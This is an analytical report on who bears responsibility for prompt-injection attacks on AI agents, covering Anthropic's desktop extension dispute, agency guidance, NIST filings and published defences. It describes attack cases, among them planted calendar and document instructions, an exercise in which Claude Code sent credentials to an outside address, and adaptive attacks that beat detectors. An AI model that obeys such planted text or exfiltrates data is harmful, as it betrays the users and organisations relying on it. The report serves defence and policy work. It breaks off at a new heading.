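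CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that nobody, including Anthropic, disputed the basic facts, but the people it interviewed disagreed about who was responsible. Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai and used to direct AI work at Meta, thought complaints about Anthropic's refusal missed the point. He argued that agents exist to chain actions together, so companies should control which extensions their staff install and monitor their use, as with any software that has privileged access. He still wanted Anthropic to improve its permission boundaries.

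Steven Eric Fisher, a former director of cybersecurity at Walmart, doubted that customers could make up for flaws in the design. AI extensions do not manage identities and privileges as a mature operating system does, and a company's security staff cannot add those controls from outside. He compared their efforts to putting ropes around a wrestling ring, which does not control what happens inside it. He did not blame Anthropic alone, because the industry has no common standard for vendors to follow.

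Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC rejected the idea that such flaws simply come with autonomous agents, and instead saw a new software company moving into an area it did not understand. Rock Lambros, head of the security firm RockCyber, pointed out that Anthropic had built a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, and then shipped the desktop extensions without one. Paz said that Microsoft's Copilot and two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, ask permission before going beyond the user's request.

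Yet Dickson and Lambros also thought customers should take precautions. Dickson thought organisations should expect start-ups to make such mistakes and protect their browsers. Lambros wanted every company to check, before switching agents on, whether it had restricted the chaining of tools. Hardly anyone in the article thought deployers could leave agents unrestricted, but opinions differed on how far the deployer's duty excuses the vendor.

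Geordie AI offers the fullest defence of Anthropic's refusal. It argues that a fix would have to stop Claude from chaining tools, separate the tools' privileges or solve prompt injection. The first two would break useful work, and nobody knows how to do the third. But LayerX had asked for a smaller change that would keep calendar text from reaching a command tool until the user had knowingly agreed at least once. Claude could still chain its tools after that. Geordie AI itself recommends that agents never run code without an explicit human decision. Even a small change might have taken a lot of work, however, since Paz expected a proper fix to take weeks and require a full redesign.

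Anthropic has since applied its position to a second product, Cowork, its agent for office work. *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains the change. Cowork at first ran local MCP servers inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit there, tended to break when the virtual machine changed, and sometimes had to work with a database or another program on the real computer. It now treats them as it does in Claude Desktop, like any software a user might install, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

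These reasons partly answer Lambros, since a tool for working with the user's own programs may be useless in a sandbox. They do not explain why there was no check between the calendar and the command tool. There is no sign that Anthropic has since sandboxed the desktop extensions.

### What six government agencies ask

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with two American security agencies and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance has a chapter for each stage of an agent's lifecycle and names each chapter's intended readers. Its term "operators" roughly means deployers.

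- Developers should design the agent to take account of how trustworthy each source of text is. They should give it its own identity and the fewest permissions that its tasks require, and build in points where a person can stop it. An agent approved for low-risk work should be unable to move on to riskier work by itself.
- Vendors share the development chapter with developers. It asks them to attack the agent in tests, filter its input for planted instructions, verify components from other suppliers, choose defaults that fail safely and keep full logs. Vendors also share the chapters on deployment and operation with operators.
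- Operators should extend an agent's access in stages, isolate it, monitor what it does and require human approval where a mistake would be costly. The system's designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary, and must not leave that decision to the agent.

Three of the guidance's four chapters have vendors among their main readers, more than for either of the other groups. A vendor therefore cannot cite it to show that security is the customer's job alone. But the last two chapters address vendors and operators together without dividing the tasks between them, so each could assume that the other is doing the monitoring.

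One of the agencies' invented cases shows how a deployer can be at fault. To speed up purchasing, a company gives an agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The attacker needed a weak tool, but the loss was large because the company had granted such broad access and never reviewed it again.

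The agencies treat accountability mainly as a problem of evidence. When several agents share a task such as approving payments, each has access to only part of it, the logs are fragmented, and nobody can easily tell which component or design choice caused a mistake. The agencies therefore want agents to keep logs by default and deployers' policies to define "legal accountability and risk ownership", so that somebody is clearly responsible for errors. Such policies can identify who is in charge inside the company, but they don't settle whether the company or its vendor should bear the loss, because a company's internal policy cannot bind its vendor.

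Under the guidance, organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give it broad or unrestricted access. They should also consider using a simpler method or dropping the task altogether. Taken literally, these limits rule out many products already on sale. An ordinary work mailbox contains salary discussions and draft contracts, so an agent that can read it and send messages is handling sensitive material.

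The agencies do not insist that readers follow their advice literally, and they seem to expect many to go further than they recommend. They begin by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They later recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions, which a company that followed the advice literally would seldom need.

### Uses that should wait

Security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) took a stricter position in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*. He was responding to an attack on ChatGPT demonstrated by a researcher named Bargury. In a shared document, Bargury hid instructions to search the user's Google Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use, and send them out by the same image trick as in EchoLeak. ChatGPT encountered these instructions when the user asked it to summarise a meeting. Schneier wrote that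 the attack should make everybody "stop and really think before deploying any AI agents", because no agentic system was secure against such attacks. He also accused most developers of pretending that the problem did not exist.

Models have become harder to fool since then, but Anthropic still wrote in May 2026 that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective". Whether a small remaining chance of a successful attack is a reason to wait depends on L and the number of attempts an attacker can make. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends a thousand emails has a 63% chance of at least one success. A company might accept that risk for an agent that sorts newsletters, but it would be reckless to accept it for one that can pay invoices.

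In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that Gartner objected to default settings that "prioritize user experience over security". Besides indirect prompt injection, Gartner listed the risks of stolen credentials, mistaken purchases and employees having the browser complete their security training for them. Gartner made the call to block AI browsers, but a UK government agency also flagged them as a potential threat, according to APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'*.

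The advice was hard to apply from the start. Gartner defined an AI browser as one with an AI sidebar and the ability to act on websites for the user. Thurrott's *Gartner* observed that Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, already met this definition, and that Google was adding similar abilities to Chrome. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called a blanket ban futile because the technology had already spread throughout companies. That is a good objection to banning particular browsers, but a company can still forbid the agent features on machines that handle sensitive work.

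Gartner does not appear to have revised or withdrawn its advice, but the advice has become harder to follow. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, left its trial stage in August 2026 and is available on every paid plan, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs whose companies have already let agents in and who are struggling to limit the agents' excessive access.

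Delaying the use of agents also has drawbacks. Anthropic argues that agents can now do work that once required a person or a whole team, so the loss from going without them is a strong reason to adopt them, as long as vendors can make them safe. Anthropic profits from adoption, but the loss it describes is real. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk will depend on the task, and the deployer is better placed than the vendor to judge that.

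### Companies with a security team, and everybody else

A large company can do much of what Anthropic expects of its customers. Geordie AI advises security teams to find out who has installed both a tool that reads outside text and a tool that runs commands, and then forbid the combination or run Claude Desktop in a virtual machine. Anthropic also supplies an allowlist that removes every extension the customer has not approved.

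But the allowlist is off by default. Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist* explains that staff can use every extension in the company's registry until an account owner turns the list on. A security team will probably find that setting, but a ten-person firm on the same Team plan may have nobody assigned to look for it.

Anthropic's marketing also makes its defence less convincing. Anthropic told LayerX that the feature was a local development tool, but its *Deploying enterprise-grade MCP servers with desktop extensions* recommends the feature to organisations and promises "fine-grained admin controls". In its installation instructions, Anthropic invites users to choose from "Anthropic-reviewed" tools. Many people would take this as an assurance that the tools are safe to use together. Reviewers can find malware in a calendar connector, but they cannot check the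 events that strangers will later add to the calendar. Anthropic made the same distinction in May, when it warned that auditing a connector does not mean its data has been audited.

Even a good security team can see only part of what Cowork does. The virtual machine that contains it also keeps out the monitoring software that companies run on employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

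Some access never goes through the employer. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a flaw in Dispatch, a Claude feature for sending work from a phone or browser to a computer. If an employee signed in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, a malicious extension in their browser at home could run commands on the laptop. This attack did not need a hidden instruction, but it complicates the view that whoever grants access should answer for it, because the employer might not know about the account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman, whose firm sells security products, says that other Claude features have the same underlying design.

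A consumer has far less control than any of these companies. The allowlist is available only on Team and Enterprise plans, and a consumer has no security staff to check which tools are dangerous together. Anthropic wrote in its explanation of Cowork's design that a non-technical office worker should not be expected to judge computer commands. It said administrators should set a boundary that is absolute and always on where a typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions. A consumer at home has no administrator, so Anthropic's reasoning implies that the vendor should set the boundary.

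### What the user agreed to

Anthropic's reply to LayerX relied on consent. Consent is a good reason to leave a loss with someone who understood the risk and could have refused it. The user in LayerX's example had agreed that Claude could read the calendar and that it could run commands. Each permission can be reasonable alone, but the danger came from the combination, which neither permission described. The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of tools. Someone with ten tools has given ten permissions, but those tools form 45 pairs. Geordie AI, though sympathetic to Anthropic, says that users need to be shown which combinations are risky before they can manage the responsibility.

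Users are sometimes not asked to approve a connection, and they cannot accept or refuse one they don't know exists. eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* reports that the security researcher Alexander Hanff found that installing Claude Desktop on his Mac had added a file to the folders of several browsers, including some he had not installed. The file gave three browser extensions advance approval to communicate with the app, though Hanff had not been asked. Nobody has shown that the extensions are malicious.

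When software does ask for permission, people soon stop paying attention. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to justify a product change.

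However, its figures for real users support the same conclusion. Users approved 97% of requests in Claude Code, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told it not to ask again about commands. The "permission to run them without prompts" in Anthropic's reply to LayerX may therefore be quite ordinary, and is weak evidence that anyone had weighed the risk.

Employees of AI companies can be fooled too. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like routine work, but one step told Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it, and in 25 repeat runs, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Anthropic concluded that, once a user has been fooled into giving the instruction, the only reliable defence is to limit what the agent can reach.

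In October 2026 Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would, by default, stop asking users to approve each action. Instead, an automated check would allow safe actions and block risky ones. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether this covers desktop extensions. Wherever it applies, Anthropic's software now makes a decision that the company had told LayerX was the user's. If the check lets a harmful action through, Anthropic can no longer say that the user approved it.

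## The case for dividing responsibility by what each party controls

On a third view, each party should answer for the parts of a system it can inspect and change. By that standard, Anthropic took on responsibility when it moved approvals from users to its own software. Supporters of this view usually borrow it from cloud computing, where providers and customers have long divided security work this way.

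### What carries over from the cloud

Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, use a shared responsibility model in which the provider secures the platform and the customer secures what it puts there. Amazon, the largest provider, calls these "security of the cloud" and "security in the cloud". If a customer rents a server, Amazon guards the building, maintains the machines and keeps one customer's programs separate from another's. The customer updates the operating system, sets up the firewall and decides who may log in. The division depends on the product. For online email, the provider also looks after the operating system and the mail program, so customers have little to secure except their accounts, permissions and data.

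A 2019 theft from the American bank Capital One shows how dividing responsibility by control makes it easier to identify who was at fault. The intruder exploited a badly configured firewall on the bank's rented Amazon servers to obtain credentials, then copied data on about 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians. Amazon said the bank had misconfigured its own firewall, and in 2020 a US banking regulator fined the bank $80 million. Investigators could tell from the settings whose responsibility the mistake was. But Amazon could have helped too. Within months of the bank's announcement, it released a version of its credential service that is harder to exploit in this way.

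Some of this applies directly to AI agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, points out that an agent is code running on a computer. It inherits all of an employee's permissions if it runs on their laptop, but on a cloud server the customer can confine it to a limited role and a small part of the network. These controls are deterministic, meaning ordinary software enforces them whatever the model writes. AWS makes money renting out such servers, but the same limits work on anyone's servers. A deployer that leaves them off has made much the same mistake as Capital One, and an investigator could find it in the same way.

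The comparison with cloud services doesn't hold for the model itself. A cloud customer can read its firewall rules and correct them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, which most commercial providers don't release. Some models are free to download and retrain, but even these have no single line that a customer could delete to stop the model obeying instructions in an email. The provider can't fix the model that way either. It can retrain the model and measure whether attacks succeed less often, which gives it more control over the model than anyone else has, but much less than Amazon has over its servers.

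What the provider controls and what the customer controls are also harder to separate in an AI system than on a rented server. A customer's files on a rented server do not normally affect how Amazon keeps its customers apart. But a document that the customer gives to a model joins the same token sequence as the instructions, and can change what the model does next. After a successful attack by email, the provider can correctly say that the customer let the email in, and the customer can correctly say that the model obeyed it.

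### The Frontier Model Forum's five roles

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies. Its 2026 issue brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, calls agent security "a shared responsibility" and divides it among five kinds of party. The Forum holds that guidance should fit the layers each party directly controls, but it applies this principle unevenly.

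The Forum gives its most concrete list of safeguards to deployers, which it defines as companies that serve an agent to users. This includes many application developers as well as employers. Deployers can run the agent in a sandbox, give it the least access it needs, watch for unusual behaviour, check its inputs and outputs and, "where appropriate", keep audit logs. An auditor could verify most of these measures quickly, although a company without logs could claim that they weren't appropriate in its case.

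The companies that train the models have vaguer tasks. They can anticipate how customers will use a model, assess general risks and collaborate with others on safeguards, and they have "ongoing work to do" on prompt injection. It is hard to imagine a company failing an audit of these tasks. A checkable duty would name a test, a required result and a deadline.

The Forum defines a group of tool and harness suppliers (a harness is the software that manages a model's prompts, memory and use of tools) but gives them no task in its list of roles. This is a serious omission because a supplier's service let the data out in EchoLeak, and a supplier's kit was at the centre of the MCP dispute. Third parties, such as shops and websites that agents visit, "may be able to detect an agent's scope of authority", but this wording doesn't require them to do anything. Users decide what to use agents for and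 which permissions to grant. The Forum thinks users need to understand the risks but doesn't say who should explain them.

The brief therefore gives the clearest duties to those who put agents into service and the vaguest to the Forum's own supporters in their role as model developers. This is partly for a technical reason, since a sandbox is easy to specify but no known training method guarantees resistance to hidden instructions. But the Forum also describes several precise measures that some developers already take. One is to stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already in a public index, which blocks a common way of smuggling data out. The Forum could have made this a duty for everyone who builds a harness. It presents the brief as a preliminary overview, so a later version may do so.

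### The US consultation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency that writes technical guidance but cannot regulate. CAISI consulted the public on AI agent security from 8 January to 9 March 2026, and NIST said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers agents whose actions change something outside the system. It leaves out chatbots and document-search assistants that do not act autonomously. EchoLeak, the best-documented attack of this kind, arguably fell outside the consultation because the Copilot feature only answered a question and the employee's browser sent the data.

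One of NIST's questions was central to dividing responsibility between parties. It asked what information model developers should give to the companies that build on their models, and which disclosures might help attackers. EU law already requires providers of general-purpose models to supply some of this information. The question was not among the nine that NIST asked busy respondents to answer first. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) indexes the filings by the questions they addressed. By its index, OpenAI answered the two questions just before this one but skipped it, while Google wrote mainly about threats and security practices. The defence company Lockheed Martin and Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models, answered it.

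Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 930 comments, of which Wallsten and Lam counted over 80 as substantive. NIST's own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5), found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats is holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. A model provider and a dissatisfied customer could accept all of these points and still disagree about which of them is responsible for what.

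Wallsten and Lam found more specific agreement in the filings they reviewed. Commenters commonly ranked indirect prompt injection as the main threat, and several, including the Frontier Model Forum and the AI search company Perplexity, wanted at least one deterministic control outside the model. For companies that sell models, this is a considerable concession that the model's own resistance is not enough. Such a control also moves work to whoever builds or runs the software around the model, which in many products is another company.

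### The filings and the interests behind them

The Frontier Model Forum, in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), described prompt injection as "a currently unsolved weakness in large language models" and suggested that NIST invest in research on it. It listed unsafe configuration as a separate risk, warning that weak settings can turn one manipulated prompt into a much wider breach. Both statements are accurate, but they also suit the Forum's members, because they present the weakness in the members' own products as a research problem and the weakness in a customer's set-up as a mistake.

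The Future of Life Institute sells no AI products, but it campaigns on large-scale risks from AI and generally favours stronger controls. In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the institute, Mallah (2026) argued that organisations will adopt security practices once failure clearly exposes them to legal claims. He wanted NIST to work with legal authorities to confirm that existing American law makes developers and deployers liable for harm. He also called for mandatory incident reports above a certain scale, risk assessments by people with no commercial stake, and a compulsory list of every agent's components and their known vulnerabilities. He wanted every action by an agent to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. Mallah said that developers, deployers and users should all be liable, but he did not address the harder question of how to divide a loss among them.

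Banks are deployers, and regulators and customers hold them to account for what their AI systems do. They therefore want facts from their vendors, but they do not want new rules for themselves. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for guidance that is voluntary and favours no particular technology. FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides* reports that their joint letter also recommended a "nutrition label" for agents, which vendors would share under controlled conditions, and guides to help a bank establish which system is acting, what it may do and what records exist if something goes wrong. The small banks' association, ICBA, was blunter about vendors in its *Letter to NIST Concerning AI Agents* (2026), which calls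 for "clear accountability across the vendor ecosystem" and for tightly limited agents by default in high-risk settings. Small banks are less likely than large ones to be able to negotiate either for themselves.

ACT | The App Association (2026) represents small software companies, although Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of its funding. It argued that risk depends more on the authority an agent receives than on the model, so security requirements should increase with that authority. In the policy principles attached to its filing, it wrote that those with the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk should have the incentive to do so, which is close to Calabresi's argument about the cheapest cost avoider. But it opposed any requirement to reveal trade secrets and warned that broad disclosure could help attackers. Its members need information from model providers,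 and their own customers will want the same from them.

Mallah, the banks and the small developers all want somebody to document what an agent is and what it may do. They disagree about whether this should be mandatory, and each filer most strongly supports the documents that another party would have to write.

Wallsten and Lam report that Amazon and Microsoft wanted NIST to add agent-specific guidance to its existing frameworks rather than start a new one. This is sensible, since agents run on ordinary computers, and also convenient for companies that already employ people to follow those frameworks. Google asked for shared benchmarks for agents, which would measure its own models too.

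### An email assistant with three companies behind it

Suppose an estate agency with 40 staff buys an email assistant from a small software firm, which built the assistant on a model it rents from a large provider. A stranger emails the agency about a flat and hides an instruction in the message telling the assistant to find emails about buyers' deposits and forward them.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief has a similar example and offers three ways to limit the damage. The assistant could read email only from trusted senders, have access to less of the inbox, or send email only to approved recipients. An estate agency can't use the first, because its customers start out as strangers. The third would stop this attack, but the software firm has to build the list of approved recipients, and the agency has to keep it short and up to date.

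| Duty | Who can do it | What an auditor could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist planted instructions, and publish how often it still fails | Model provider | Test results for each version of the model |
| Remove invisible text from incoming email, and block outside links and images in answers | Software firm | What happens to a set of test emails |
| Build the list of approved recipients and ship it switched on | Software firm | The default settings |
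| Choose which mailboxes the assistant may read, and maintain the list | Estate agency | The current settings and the dates of past reviews |
| Record what the assistant read and did | Software firm creates the log, agency keeps it | The log |
| Question a request to email an unfamiliar address | Employee | Very little, since a click records approval and not thought |

Every row has an owner, but the table leaves out some work that the attack makes necessary.

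Testing the whole combination is one such job. The model provider tests its model without this firm's software, the firm tests its software on invented mailboxes, and the agency wouldn't know how to test the system. Mallah wants tests in a full replica of the working system, with attacks through every source the agent will read, but none of the three companies has all the parts needed to build one. The provider will also release new versions of the model. A version that resists more attacks on average can still be vulnerable to one that the previous version resisted, so the firm's old results are weak evidence about the new version, and nobody has agreed to repeat the tests.

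After a leak, the evidence is scattered too. The provider may have the text that went into the model, the firm has a record of the assistant's actions, and the agency has the email. According to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility when an agent fails, which requires durable logs. Mallah found that consumer agents largely lack logs that users can read and that nobody can alter undetected, and he saw no technical barrier to providing them. NIST is still working on the related problem of how an agent proves who it is and what it may do. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), only the second post in NIST's series on the subject, appeared in late October.

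Then someone has to warn the software firm's other customers, who have the same vulnerability, and the makers of other products built on the same model, which may have it too. An agency that spots the planted email has little reason to announce that its assistant leaked buyers' deposits, and Mallah argues that such incentives make voluntary reporting too incomplete to rely on. It may also be unclear whether there is an incident to report. According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions do not fit an agent that causes harm while using its legitimate access. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) has a new category for AI systems that act outside their instructions, but it excludes actions directed by an adversary, so a planted email would have to count as an ordinary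 security incident.

The last gap is that dividing duties by control settles who should take which precaution, but not who bears a loss that no party's precautions prevented. Because the weakness is probabilistic, there will be such losses. Suppose the provider trained its model well, the firm built every safeguard in the table, and the agency kept its list of approved recipients short. A criminal has taken over the mailbox of a solicitor on that list, and the assistant forwards the deposit messages there, exposing the buyers' details. Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster voiced a similar concern about payments in June 2026. He worried about whether the law was ready for a payment that goes wrong because of something an agent did.

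### Pointing elsewhere

Critics of shared responsibility object that it lets each party shift responsibility to another, much as happened in the MCP dispute. Anthropic left input checks to developers, LangChain left them to people building applications with its toolkit, and Cursor's maker relied on the user to accept the change.

Sharing a loss weakens each company's reason to prevent it. Suppose a precaution would cost the software firm £5,000 a year and reduce the expected loss from attacks by £12,000. The precaution is worth taking, but if the three companies split all losses equally, the firm saves only £4,000 by taking it, so it doesn't. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that this problem is general. When people can observe only a team's joint result, no way of splitting the whole result gives every member enough reason to do its part.

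Supporters usually reply to the critics that companies can write the duties down and have someone audit them. Holmström's condition explains why this might work, since an audit makes each member's conduct visible. If the contract names the precaution and the firm must pay the entire loss whenever it has skipped that precaution, skipping it costs the firm at least £12,000 a year, so the firm will spend the £5,000 to take it.

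Several commenters describe parts of such a system. The banks' nutrition label would record what the vendor had promised. BBB National Programs, which runs certification schemes and would gain business from more of them, cited its work on AI hiring tools as evidence that voluntary rules can work with independent review. Wallsten and Lam expect that NIST's guidance will not stay voluntary in practice, because courts are likely to use it as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may demand it. That would give the duties some force, provided that the guidance says whose duty each one is. A list addressed to developers, deployers and users together would not help a court decide which of them was responsible.

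Audits also favor safeguards that are easy to check. An auditor can confirm in minutes that the list of approved recipients is on, but cannot confirm that the model will withstand next year's attacks. A proposal from TechNet, a group of technology executives, would partly address this. According to Cybersecurity Dive, TechNet asked NIST for standards based on results, as in aviation, where regulators set outcomes and leave the design to the manufacturer. TechNet was arguing against prescriptive rules, but such a standard would demand far more of model providers than the Frontier Model Forum's "ongoing work", because they would have to keep the attack success rate below a stated limit on a stated test.

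ACT warns that fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, and a 40-person estate agency will not commission an audit of its email assistant. The software firm could pay for one audit and show it to all its customers. Spreading the cost this way makes the audit cheap per customer, as it does for the vendor's repairs.

A contract could close the last gap by stating who pays when everyone has done their part. The estate agency is unlikely to be able to negotiate such a clause, because it buys on the software firm's standard terms, and the software firm buys on the model provider's.

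## Can models be trained or filtered to ignore hidden instructions?

The results-based standard that TechNet suggests would set a maximum attack success rate for model providers, meaning the share of attempts in which attackers get what they wanted. That makes sense only if providers can lower the rate and testers can measure it. Training and filters are probabilistic controls. They lower the rate, but attacks can still succeed because a model has no built-in check on who wrote a sentence. It is harder to establish how low the rate stays once attackers know about the defence and keep trying.

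### Ranking instructions by source

Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI set out a widely used training method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The method ranks the developer's standing instructions highest, the user's requests next, and text returned by tools lowest. The researchers generated examples in which lower-ranked text conflicted with higher-ranked text, and trained the model to answer as if the conflicting text weren't there. For web pages and tool results, they used a simpler rule and trained the model to ignore every instruction.

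That rule is too blunt for many agents. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps in its manual, or to do whatever a colleague's email asks. The model must then work out which instructions the user wanted it to follow, and an attacker can disguise a planted instruction as one of them. This may be why the Claude models in Andrews' test mostly obeyed her planted headers once the user told them to follow the site's directions.

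Only someone who can retrain the model can add this protection. For most commercial models that means the provider, and customers get whatever ranking of instructions it has trained in. Anyone with the skill and computing power can retrain a model that is free to download, and academic researchers have published methods for doing so. One method, StruQ, puts the request and the outside text in separate marked sections and trains the model to obey only the request.

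### Marking outside text as data

An application developer who cannot retrain the model can still change how the product presents text to it. Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed a method called Spotlighting in 2024. In one version, the software inserts a special character between the words of an incoming email and tells the model never to obey text marked this way. In their tests on GPT models, the attack success rate fell from over 50% to below 2%. A simpler method, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model reads the request last.

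Both methods take little effort, and a developer can add them to almost any product. But the marks are just more tokens in the input, so the model may still ignore them.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate, usually small model that reads incoming text or the main model's output and classifies it as safe or unsafe. A vendor can build one into its product, as Microsoft did with its email filter. Application developers can download several for free, and a deployer can buy one and place it in front of an assistant that someone else made. Google trains its detectors on known attacks and synthetic variations of them, and keeps retraining the detectors.

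Detectors have a problem with rare events that has nothing to do with clever attackers. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless documents. A company's assistant reads a million documents, of which 100 contain attacks. The detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 documents, which comes to 9,999 false alarms. The share of flagged documents that contain an attack is therefore

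95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

At one minute per flagged document, a reviewer would need about 168 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work, to find those 95 attacks. Automatically blocking every flagged document would also block about 10,000 legitimate ones. Khodayari and colleagues found roughly eight injected pages per million on the public web. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every seven or eight injected pages it caught.

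To get down to one false alarm per attack caught, the company in this example would need a detector that wrongly flags about one harmless document in 10,500. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more attacks. False alarms matter less when a flag has a mild consequence, such as removing the links from an email instead of quarantining it.

### Attacking the model and retraining it

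Vendors also build software that attacks their own models, then train the models on the attacks that worked. Google DeepMind (2025) used this kind of automated red-teaming to build a large set of realistic scenarios containing planted instructions designed to obtain sensitive information. It trained Gemini to ignore those instructions and do what the user had asked. The company reported that attacks succeeded significantly less often, with no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

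Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one attacker, a model that suggests a text to plant, gets a score from the system under attack, and uses the score to improve the text. The attacker doesn't know what the user has been discussing, so a strong text has to extract private information across many different conversations. Google makes its attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

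Anyone with access to a model can run such tests, but only someone who can retrain it can use the results to change it. Application developers can use the results to choose between models or adjust their own software.

Google also tested simpler defences from other researchers. According to SecurityBrief, these worked well against basic attacks but less well against adaptive ones, which attackers design or adjust to beat a particular defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind's report on this work, therefore treats adaptive testing as a continuous process.

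### Defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Most had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Ten were designed to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave.

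Their automated attacks all worked in a loop, proposing text, scoring how close it came to succeeding, and using the best candidates to propose new ones. In the search version, a language model rewrote earlier attempts. The reinforcement-learning version retrained the attacking model as it went. A third version used the target model's internal calculations, which outsiders can see only if they have a copy of the model. The researchers also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to find attacks by hand.

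For four of the defences, the paper gives a result against ready-made attacks that can stand beside the new one:

| Defence | How it works | Ready-made attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% succeeded | Over 95% succeeded |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% succeeded | Over 95% succeeded |
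| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% succeeded | 96% succeeded |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the outside text stops a test model from repeating a secret key | Almost none got past it | All got past it |

The researchers got the 1% figures by running a standard benchmark themselves, and the other two figures come from the defences' developers. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. Three of the four detectors, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The two jailbreak defences did no better.

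Attackers can succeed more often when they know how a defence works, as tests of MELON show. MELON runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the outside text. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from a planted instruction. An attack built without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. Once the attacking software had the details, it found a way to make the planted instruction apply only in the run with the user's actual request, and the success rate rose to 95%.

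These percentages measure the defences against a very well-equipped attacker. The researchers did not tightly limit computing power, and for the detectors they gave the attacking software the detector's confidence score, which a criminal would seldom have. But the contestants had less information and still beat every defence they faced. On a subset where the researchers compared the two, the search software succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants, taken together, succeeded every time. The researchers also warn against comparing the defences with one another, because the tests differed.

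Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because they stop some crude attacks, and most attacks found in scans of the public web have been crude. Vendors can also improve on published methods. In late 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that combined many known techniques. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without added safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the extension's original launch, and 1.4% with improved ones. With the improved safeguards, 1.9% of attacks succeeded against the weaker Sonnet 4.5, so in this test good safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. The attacker adapted and had 100 attempts in each test environment. However, Anthropic built both the attacker and the safeguards, and an outsider might have thought of an attack that neither covered.

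### Attacks that change the task

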